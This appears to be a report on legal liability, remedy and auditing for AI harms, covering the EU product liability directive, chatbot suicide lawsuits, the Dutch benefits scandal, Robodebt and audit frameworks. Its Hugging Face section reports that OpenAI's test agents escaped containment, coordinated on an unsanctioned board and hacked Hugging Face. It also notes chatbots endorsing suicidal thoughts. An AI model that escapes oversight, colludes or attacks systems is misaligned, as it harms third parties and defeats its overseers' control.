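| An AI agent destroys someone's family photos | Yes, but there may be no loss to pay for if she has a backup |
| An AI agent loses a customer's savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
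| Hiring software rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| AI agents break into a company's servers | No, because only people can claim |

The savings example matters now because, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive will not change that. Victims can still sue under other laws, such as contract or discrimination law, but without the directive's help with evidence.

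That help could be considerable. If a family sues the triage vendor and presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the software was defective if the vendor fails to disclose that evidence, if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The vendor can try to rebut each presumption.

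The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that many member states have had very limited disclosure rules until now, so this may be the biggest practical change. It would help in cases like the earlier one, where there was a 29% chance that a system had caused each person's loss, provided the loss was an injury. The vendor would have to disprove causation, though it might use the same statistics to do so. But the duty covers only evidence the company has. A vendor that never tested its software on older women has no test results to hand over, so unless some other law requires testing or records, disclosure may expose careful companies more than careless ones.

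The new rules apply only to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 law continues to govern older ones, including AI systems already on sale. Member states also have to write the directive into national law, and at least one looks likely to be late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a post on a small Austrian business blog, that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

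### The law the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims (Council of the European Union, 2024). It might have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as the rejected job applicant. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify European rules and help Europe compete (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

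On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should be liable for harm just as the maker of an exploding phone charger would be, and wanted a new law that also covered testing and development. The Product Liability Directive exempts manufacturers that never put their product on the market or into service, so it would probably not cover a model that escapes during a test. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation.

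Kokalari's case is stronger on prevention than on compensation. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, explains in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that since August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the EU's AI Office to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and fine them. But a fine does not compensate the person harmed. The legislative package that Kokalari steered through Parliament also delayed a core part of the Act, so injured people have fewer mandatory safety rules to rely on when they ask a court to presume a defect.

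### The chatbot lawsuits

In the United States, the first important ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The company argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the service was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it, and she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech.

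A missing age check falls fairly clearly on the product side of that line. A chatbot trained to agree with whatever a depressed teenager tells it is harder to place, because the design causes harm through words. European courts may face the same difficulty, since the directive covers software but not information. No jury or appeal court decided the question in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

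AI companies may also have lost a defence that protected social media companies for decades. Section 230 of a 1996 law shields online services from liability for what their users post. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts had rejected this defence for chatbots by June 2026. More than 20 suits were then pending against OpenAI alone.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as unfair competition. OpenAI answered that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. In February 2026 the California Superior Court's *Order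 Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with others against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the group had twelve cases, with similar claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, expected three more suits it filed in October to join.

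OpenAI's defences depend on who did the harm. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit against the company, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned overlap with state court cases and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

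State governments have mostly brought a different kind of claim. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is deception. The states argue that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The deception claim gives the states an advantage over the Raines, because they can challenge a misleading promise without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Florida had already sued in June, so similar claims are now before nine state courts.

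### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

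California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. He adds that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. His two legal theories are unfair competition, based partly on misleading promises about safety, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Because public nuisance concerns danger to the community, Bonta doesn't need an injured customer, and it does not matter that the models were never on sale.

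The dispute will probably depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Bonta says it was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment with safeguards removed. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That reply may not help much in court, since OpenAI could foresee a risk that every lab had identified. It would better support an argument that OpenAI's precautions were no worse than its rivals'. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he challenges. The case is weeks old, and no court has tested his allegations.

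### Did the lawsuits change the products?

Character.AI and OpenAI both added protections for minors after bereaved parents sued them, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

| Date | Lawsuits, laws and public pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; national press coverage follows | Character.AI announces stricter content limits for minors and pop-ups with a suicide helpline |
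| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue; national press coverage follows | OpenAI lists safeguards it hopes to improve |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions both companies (11th); Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate (16th) | OpenAI launches parental controls (29th) |
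| October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots (13th); senators propose banning such chatbots for minors (28th) | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s (29th), effective by 25 November |
| July to November 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July); California sues (16 November) | OpenAI strengthens safeguards before California sues |

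OpenAI's parental controls are the product change most closely linked to a lawsuit. ChatGPT had been available for almost three years without them, and OpenAI released them 34 days after the Raines sued. Bloomberg Government noted in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) that OpenAI published its list of planned safeguards on the day of the suit. The suit probably at least brought the controls forward, but a company can rarely design and release such a feature in a month, so OpenAI may have begun the work earlier. The lawsuit also produced much of the press coverage, so the effect of fear of damages can't be separated from that of embarrassment. No court had yet ruled on any of the Raines' claims.

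Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is harder to credit to Garcia's lawsuit. It came a year after she sued and five months after the judge's ruling, but only 16 days after California's law and one day after the senators' proposal. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. California's law did not require a ban, so the company went further than it had to, perhaps to avoid stricter laws, further suits or both. Meta's case is partly comparable. It restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025, about two weeks after Reuters published an investigation of Meta's internal guidelines. This suggests that press and political pressure can produce similar changes without a bereaved family's lawsuit.

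OpenAI added safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in but before California sued, so the suit cannot have caused them. Fear of being sued might have contributed, and so might the shock of the incident. The suit could still lead to further changes if Bonta wins the order he is seeking.

The effect of a court order is clearer than that of a pending claim. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already blocked the account, so the order only prevented it from restoring access before the hearing. The order protected one woman and did not change the product.

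None of this shows that fewer young people came to harm. Parental controls help only families who switch them on, and the attorneys general allege that some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots' rate of bad responses to suicidal users fell between 2024 and 2025. Litigation may have contributed, but companies also released better models in those years, and the estimate does not separate the two effects. Lawsuits probably sped up some visible changes, mostly through publicity and the threat of further consequences, but their effect on harm is unknown.

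### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). The company reported a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, December 2026), and the sale still needs court approval. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it.

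This is close to the $30 million company in the earlier worked example, for which a worthwhile safeguard was not profitable. Suppose ten families each won $10 million against a company whose only asset was $32 million from such a sale. They could recover at most 32 cents on the dollar, and probably much less, because people with injury claims usually rank behind lenders whose loans are secured on the company's assets. Character.AI says its service will keep running under the new owner. American bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take over a business without its old debts, so a product can stay in use after the company that owed compensation for it is gone.

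If the company responsible for the harm cannot pay, victims need someone else who can. In Garcia's case that could have been Google, and in Europe it could be the developer of a defective model inside another company's app. The European Parliament and Council did not require manufacturers to carry insurance. They allowed but did not oblige member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

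## What remedy do people harmed by AI receive, and is the fault corrected?

An organisation can reverse a decision, pay compensation or apologise as soon as someone complains, without waiting for a court. On one view a responsible AI programme should start with these remedies, because an organisation is responsible if it repairs the harm it causes. The case is partly moral, since the person harmed has a claim on the organisation, and partly practical. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, borrows an argument from information security, where specialists accept that even the best defences sometimes fail and so also prepare to detect and respond to failures. An organisation that expects to repair harm also has to keep the records that would show whom it harmed and how.

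Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that many sets of published AI principles make no provision for remedy, and that "accountability" in these documents often means impact assessments, audits or oversight.

### What counts as remedy

Human rights law has the most developed account of remedy. A 2005 UN General Assembly resolution, written for victims of gross human rights violations, lists five forms of remedy.

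| Form | Meaning | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Returning the person to her earlier position | British exam authorities replaced grades set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments in 2020 |
| Compensation | Money for losses | A company pays a driver whom its software wrongly suspended |
| Rehabilitation | Medical, psychological, legal or social help | A government pays for counselling after a false fraud accusation |
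| Satisfaction | An apology, or a public account of what happened | A minister admits that a system discriminated |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Changes that prevent a recurrence | A company redesigns or withdraws the system |

Human rights law treats remedy and correction as parts of one duty, because correction is the fifth form of remedy. One form often can't replace another. For example, a student who got her grade back may already have lost her university place.

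The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, extend this thinking to companies, though they are not binding. They ask a company that has caused or contributed to harm to provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. They also ask companies to run or join a complaints process, and set eight criteria that OHCHR (2021), the UN's human rights office, describes as a benchmark for designing and judging one:

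- legitimate: the people it serves can trust it
- accessible: they know about it and can use it
- predictable: it has known steps and time limits
- equitable: complainants can get the information and advice they need
- transparent: it keeps them informed of progress
- rights-compatible: its outcomes respect human rights
- a source of continuous learning: the organisation uses complaints to prevent further harm
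- based on engagement and dialogue: users help to shape it

A company could meet most of these criteria and still reject nearly every complaint. Only rights compatibility directly concerns what the complainant receives, and only continuous learning leads to correction of the fault. A United Nations report on the Guiding Principles points out that they do not explain what counts as an effective remedy.

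### From a complaint to a corrected system

Suppose tenant-screening software confuses a woman with a stranger of the same name and reports the stranger's eviction as hers, so a landlord turns her down. A full response would take six steps.

1. **Complaint.** She learns that software played a part and finds someone to complain to.
2. **Remedy.** A reviewer corrects her record, and the company pays for her extra weeks in temporary housing.
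3. **Diagnosis.** Engineers discover that the software matches people by name and year of birth alone.
4. **Search.** The company reruns its past reports, finds 400 other people with the same error and offers them remedy too.
5. **Correction.** Engineers make the software require a full date of birth.
6. **Check.** Someone outside the team examines a random sample of new reports, to see whether false matches have become rarer and whether the stricter rule now misses genuine records.

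A company that stops after the second step has treated one person well but left 400 others with a false eviction on file. The final check matters because complaints, like recorded incidents, can fall when people simply give up reporting.

People harmed by AI may have good reason to give up seeking a remedy. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta acted on only 4% of the roughly 100,000 valid fraud reports that Facebook and Instagram users submitted each week. The fault can also go undiagnosed if the organisation keeps the system's workings secret. Teachers in Houston risked dismissal over scores from a private company's algorithm, and in 2017 a federal court found that they had no meaningful way to check those scores. The school district then settled and abandoned the system.

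Chatham House adds that individual complaints work better for serious harm to a few people than for smaller harm to many. It therefore wants organisations to let groups, or charities and ombudsmen acting for them, complain about a whole system instead of a single decision.

### How often organisations put AI harm right

The best count of what follows AI failures is *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), in which Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public repository. They developed a list of responses by studying 200 incidents in detail, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to look for those responses in all 1,060. Of the four groups of responses, acknowledgement, such as a public statement, appeared in 54% of incidents; attribution, such as an investigation or lawsuit, in 47%; remedy in 25%; and reform in 20%.

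The 25% overstates what victims received, because Xiao and colleagues count fines, dismissals and recalls as remedy. The individual responses are more informative.

| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action begun | 176 | 17% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or similar penalty | 114 | 11% |
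| AI system redesigned | 112 | 11% |
| Law or policy changed | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

Victims received compensation in about 6% of incidents, and organisations redesigned or discontinued the system in at most 15%. Organisations' statements about the incidents were often denials or justifications. For example, after a crash involving its driver-assistance system, Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

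These figures could be too low or too high. Xiao and colleagues relied mainly on press coverage, which misses quiet refunds and unannounced repairs. Some incidents also had no obvious person to compensate, such as the row over a FaceApp filter that imposed European standards of beauty. But the press favours prominent cases, where companies face the most pressure to act, so people with ordinary complaints may fare worse. The language model agreed with human coders on 87% of its decisions about responses. That is accurate enough to show that statements far outnumber payments, but not to establish the exact share of a rare response such as compensation. No one tested whether the redesigned systems caused less harm. The law does not always require a redesign. New York City, for example, requires employers to audit hiring software but not to correct any problems the audit finds.

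### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office stopped many parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). From 2013 an algorithm helped to choose whom to investigate by giving applications a risk score. It treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials who reviewed high scores could not see the reasons for them. The tax office has admitted that it gave 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

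How much parents had to repay depended on how officials read the law, not on the algorithm. Officials read it as requiring full repayment even for a small error, and the courts agreed. Some families would have been ruined even if the algorithm had been perfectly fair, so replacing the software alone would not have corrected the fault.

In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised how the tax office had treated one group of families. From 2018, parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the wider scandal. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an "unparalleled wrong" and said ministers, officials, parliament and even judges had played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned the next month.

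When Dutch ministers decided in 2020 to pay compensation, they expected several thousand victims. More than 69,000 people applied and about 44,000 received it. Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000, and the average after the main assessment is €40,400, according to Rijksoverheid's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026), a government letter to the senate. The state also took over or cancelled €887 million of debts and arrears, mostly owed by victims (NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024)). It has budgeted more than €11 billion for the whole operation.

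Officials finished the main assessments only at the end of 2025, and many parents are still waiting to be paid for their further losses. In February 2026 about 9,000 were waiting for a committee that works out each person's actual damage and can handle around 900 cases a year, so at that pace the last would wait a decade. The government is therefore steering parents to two faster routes, which pay standard amounts and mostly don't require them to prove that the demands to repay benefits caused their losses. One is an online portal, and the other is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. Payments in SGH's trial averaged €128,000 per family on top of other compensation (Dutch News' *Childcare benefit scandal compensation plan will go ahead* (2024)). Four in five parents choose SGH, although the portal is about three times faster. By September 2026 SGH was settling around 300 claims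 a month and needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven insiders and internal documents, that the generous standard payments had also gone to people who were not victims, at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains that they qualified because the tax office had supposedly stopped their benefits without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records showed that many had received such letters, but ministers blocked the use of those records. The ministry replied that it chose to believe the parents because people widely assumed the records were incomplete,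 and that it could not say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

If NRC is right, the state wrongly paid out at least €600 million in compensation. It will not reclaim the money, and the mistake also delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Still, demanding strict proof from people the state had already falsely accused would also have had drawbacks. Reliable records, checked at the start, would have reduced the conflict between speed and accuracy.

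Some corrections addressed the deeper fault. In October 2019 the highest administrative court changed its reading of the law, so that parents no longer had to repay everything over a small error. The tax office stopped using the risk model in 2020, and the government later opened a public register of its algorithms. A separate ruling in February 2020 made the government stop using SyRI, which searched for benefit and tax fraud in poorer neighbourhoods. These are changes to rules and systems, and a register alone does not show that officials now make fewer false accusations.

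### Robodebt

Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, produced false debts through simple division, without machine learning. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then truthfully report no income during six months on benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she had failed to report A$1,000 of income for every fortnight on benefits. The government then told people like her to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

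The Federal Court later found that the scheme had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debts gave evidence to a royal commission, which reported in 2023.

Officials had early warning of the fault. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that such averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, few other people could rely on them. When one woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it to zero but continued averaging. These people obtained a remedy, but the government did not correct the fault, and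 others went on receiving false debts until a second woman, Deanna Amato, pursued her case to a ruling in November 2019. The government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone.

Refunds began in July 2020 and came much faster than most Dutch payments, because the government knew exactly who had paid and how much. Compensation for the consequences took longer. A class action settlement in 2020 added A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. After the royal commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

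The government did more than end the averaging. Since December 2020, welfare recipients have reported income when their employer pays it, and payroll data help to fill in their reports, which removes much of the reason for guessing from annual figures. The government also accepted, at least in principle, the royal commission's 56 recommendations, including a clearer legal framework for automated decisions. The change in reporting is stronger evidence of correction, because accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out.

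### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sometimes orders a company that built AI models from unlawfully obtained data to delete both the data and the models. The reasoning is that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. If a model is worth $50 million, a $5 million fine would leave the company with most of that gain, while deletion would remove all of it.

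The FTC first made such an order in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively harvested Facebook users' data. The company had collapsed the year before, so the order had little left to change. A later case involved Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for five years. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years before the settlement, so the order could prevent a return to the practice but was not what ended the false accusations.

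Chapman and colleagues note that it also remains technically difficult to confirm that a model has been completely destroyed, and that regulators often lack the staff and skills for a detailed audit. A company might keep a copy, or use lawful data to rebuild a similar model with the same errors. Deletion by itself also gives nothing to the shopper whom a guard searched. Regulators may hesitate to order the deletion of a large language model over a small amount of unlawful data, because that would be a drastic response.

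Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 court orders and settlements, including cases over tobacco, opioids and privacy, to advise on lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies. They conclude that damages alone are unlikely to make products safer, especially when a company can easily absorb the cost. They recommend adding orders to remove dangerous features, make safe settings the default and pay for an independent monitor. They also want companies to keep some users on an unchanged version of the product for comparison, which would provide the missing check on whether a correction worked. Some of the team work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot makers. Their examples mostly show what courts and regulators can order, not how much harm the orders prevented.

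### Objections to starting from remedy

Remedy often comes too late to help much. Some Dutch parents are still waiting eight years after the scandal became public, and a payment now does not give families back those years. But part of the delay is avoidable. An organisation can suspend a disputed debt or dismissal until a person has checked it, which costs little and stops the harm from growing. Galinkin also presents response as something every organisation will need when prevention fails, not as a substitute for prevention.

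A more serious difficulty, for remedy as for liability, is that many people never learn that an algorithm harmed them. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that rejected more than 200 applicants because of their age. This came to light after one of them reapplied with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. Few rejected applicants would think to try that. Organisations can look for victims themselves, as in the fourth step of the tenant example, or regulators can make them do it. After Finnish police ran pictures of possible child abuse victims through a facial recognition service without proper safeguards, the data protection ombudsman ordered the police to inform the people affected. Many companies probably won't look for victims unless someone requires it, because they may owe money to the people they find.

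Some harm cannot be undone. The authorities removed more than 2,000 children from families caught up in the Dutch scandal. The government plans to apologise to them in January 2027 and has begun reviewing a limited number of their files, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). A review may still reunite some families, but it cannot give the children back the years they spent apart, and nothing can compensate someone who has died. The argument for starting from remedy fails for harm of this kind, so prevention has to come first.

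An organisation can still use remedy as a test before release by asking whether it could identify everyone affected, reach them and restore what they had lost if the system turned out to be wrong for a year. A shop could do this fairly easily if its system recommended the wrong shoes, but a welfare agency that wrongly cut off families' income could not. The agency therefore needs much stronger evidence that the system works before letting it influence the decision.

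## What does an audit of the development process examine?

An organisation that could not repair a harm has to look for faults before release, and many faults begin as design choices. Lawyers spotted the legal fault in Robodebt's averaging before the scheme began, without testing a finished system. Anyone who read the list of inputs to the Dutch tax office's risk model would have seen foreign nationality on it.

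Suppose a company that runs call centres orders software that reads CVs and picks applicants to interview. The company has already chosen which problem to solve. It wants to hire people who will stay, though it might do better to change the shifts that drive people away. The developers then choose the target, which is what the software predicts. They can't predict "a good employee" directly, so they use something the company has recorded, such as sales or attendance. They also choose which past employees the software learns from and which tests it must pass, and a manager decides whether the results are good enough for release. A mistake in any of these choices can harm applicants even if the code works as intended.

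*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points to a less obvious choice, which is how to trade one kind of error against another. A strict hiring tool rejects good applicants, while a lenient one wastes interviewers' time. Measurement can't settle which error is worse, and the applicants who suffer from the strict setting have no say in the choice.

Auditing early may also make mistakes less expensive to fix. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) cites an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix if developers find it during testing instead of design. The estimate concerns ordinary bugs, but a badly chosen target may cost even more to fix, because developers may have to collect new data and retrain the model.

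### Process and outcome audits

Process auditors examine these choices mostly through documents and interviews. An outcome audit instead tests what the finished system does, for example by comparing its error rates for different groups. Either kind can be internal, carried out by the organisation's own staff, or external. In a well-known external outcome audit, researchers tested commercial facial analysis systems and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The researchers needed only photographs and access to the products.

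External auditors can seldom examine the development process. Raji and colleagues note that they usually see only a system's outputs, because companies protect their training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Internal auditors can see the data and models and question the people who built the system, but they work for the same company and may not want to embarrass it. A company can also hire an outside firm and give it access, which partly solves both problems, though the firm may hope to be hired again.

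Every audit also needs a standard to compare the system with. Raji and colleagues suggest using the organisation's own AI principles until a firmer standard exists. This gives auditors a starting point, but it also makes the audit easy to pass for a company with vague principles.

### The five stages of an internal audit

Most of Raji's co-authors worked at Google when they published their framework, which they assembled from practices in aerospace, medical devices and finance. They designed it for auditors to use before a product's launch and warned that such work "is necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

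| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for and whom it could harm | From the product team: the product's requirements and the principles it must meet. From the auditors: an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who decided what, and interview them | A map of the people involved, interview findings, an overview of the system and a first list of possible failures |
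| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | From the product team: descriptions of the data and the model. From the auditors: a checklist of what exists |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | From both teams: a repair plan. From the auditors: a summary report, based on a file of all the records |

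In the call-centre example, the auditors begin scoping with the requirements document, which defines a good hire as someone who missed fewer than five working days in the first year. They then write the social impact assessment, which describes how the tool might change people's lives and how severe the harm could be. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. A reviewer with a chronic illness, for example, would probably notice at once that this definition of a good hire penalises people for being ill.

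During mapping, the auditors interview the developers separately. One chose attendance as the target because the company had recorded it for everyone. Another let the software use gaps in employment history because this made its predictions more accurate. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they produce software that screens out people who have been ill. Raji and colleagues include interviews largely to find combinations like this. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each failure.

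The auditors next collect a datasheet, which records where the training data came from and whom it describes, and a model card, which states the model's purpose and how well it performs for different groups. These documents can reveal a fault before anyone runs a test. In one of Raji and colleagues' examples, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger. If a document is missing, the auditors can require the product team to write it, or write it themselves. But a document written afterwards is weaker evidence, because the team may remember its decisions as better reasoned than they were.

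In the testing stage, the auditors concentrate on the failures they ranked most serious. They might give the hiring tool pairs of CVs that are identical except for an eight-month gap in one. In the final stage, they and the developers agree on a plan, and senior managers decide whether to release the product. Raji and colleagues suggest that the photo booth could go ahead after its developers retrained it on more varied faces, whereas a second example, a tool for predicting child abuse, might have to be paused or cancelled. They leave open how large a difference between groups is acceptable. They also invented the company and both of its clients, so the paper gives a detailed plan for an audit but no evidence that auditors who follow it find more faults.

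### What each kind of audit misses

Suppose an outcome auditor had tested the first version of the hiring tool on 2,000 applicants. The tool picks 30% of men and 30% of women, and between 29% and 31% of each ethnic group. Its predictions of attendance are right four times out of five, so it seems fair and fairly accurate. But 100 of the applicants have a gap in their CV because of illness, and the tool picks only 10 of them. At the usual rate it would pick 30. The auditor can't see this difference, since applicants did not state their health and the employer had good reasons not to ask. The accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem either, because the tool predicts attendance well. Attendance was the wrong thing to predict, and a process auditor can find this fault by reading the requirements document and asking who misses work.

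The developers now change the target to supervisors' ratings of how well people handled calls, remove employment gaps from the data and write everything down. A second process audit finds nothing wrong, but the component that converts CV files to text skips the right-hand column of two-column CVs. The auditors missed this because the documents describe the component as a standard part, and the auditors bypassed it by typing their test CVs straight into the model.

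An outcome audit of 4,000 real applications then compares applicants by where they were educated. The tool picks 31% of those educated locally for interview, but only 17% of the 400 educated in a country where two-column CVs are common. At the local rate, 124 of those 400 would have got an interview, but only 68 did. The audit doesn't identify the cause, so engineers have to look for it in the development process.

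With luck, either audit might have caught the other fault. An outcome auditor who thought of illness could have written test CVs with gaps, and a process auditor could have asked who had tested the file reader. But people usually test for harms they have already thought of, which is a good reason to do the process audit first and use it to decide what to measure.

### The audit at AstraZeneca

In late 2021, an outside firm carried out a process audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. The auditors compared AstraZeneca's overall arrangements for governing AI, and a selection of its projects, with the ethics principles the company had published a year earlier. They tested no models and reviewed no code, but the audit still took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of people's time, roughly what one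 full-time employee works in a year.

The hardest problems would be familiar to any large company. Staff at AstraZeneca disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager said his team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics. The company dealt with this by listing examples. Its rules excluded a routine statistical test in a research project, but covered the same kind of test if it automatically sorted patients into the groups of a clinical trial. The company also had no full list of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to tell them which projects to examine. This is a serious weakness, because the business may not think to mention its riskiest project.

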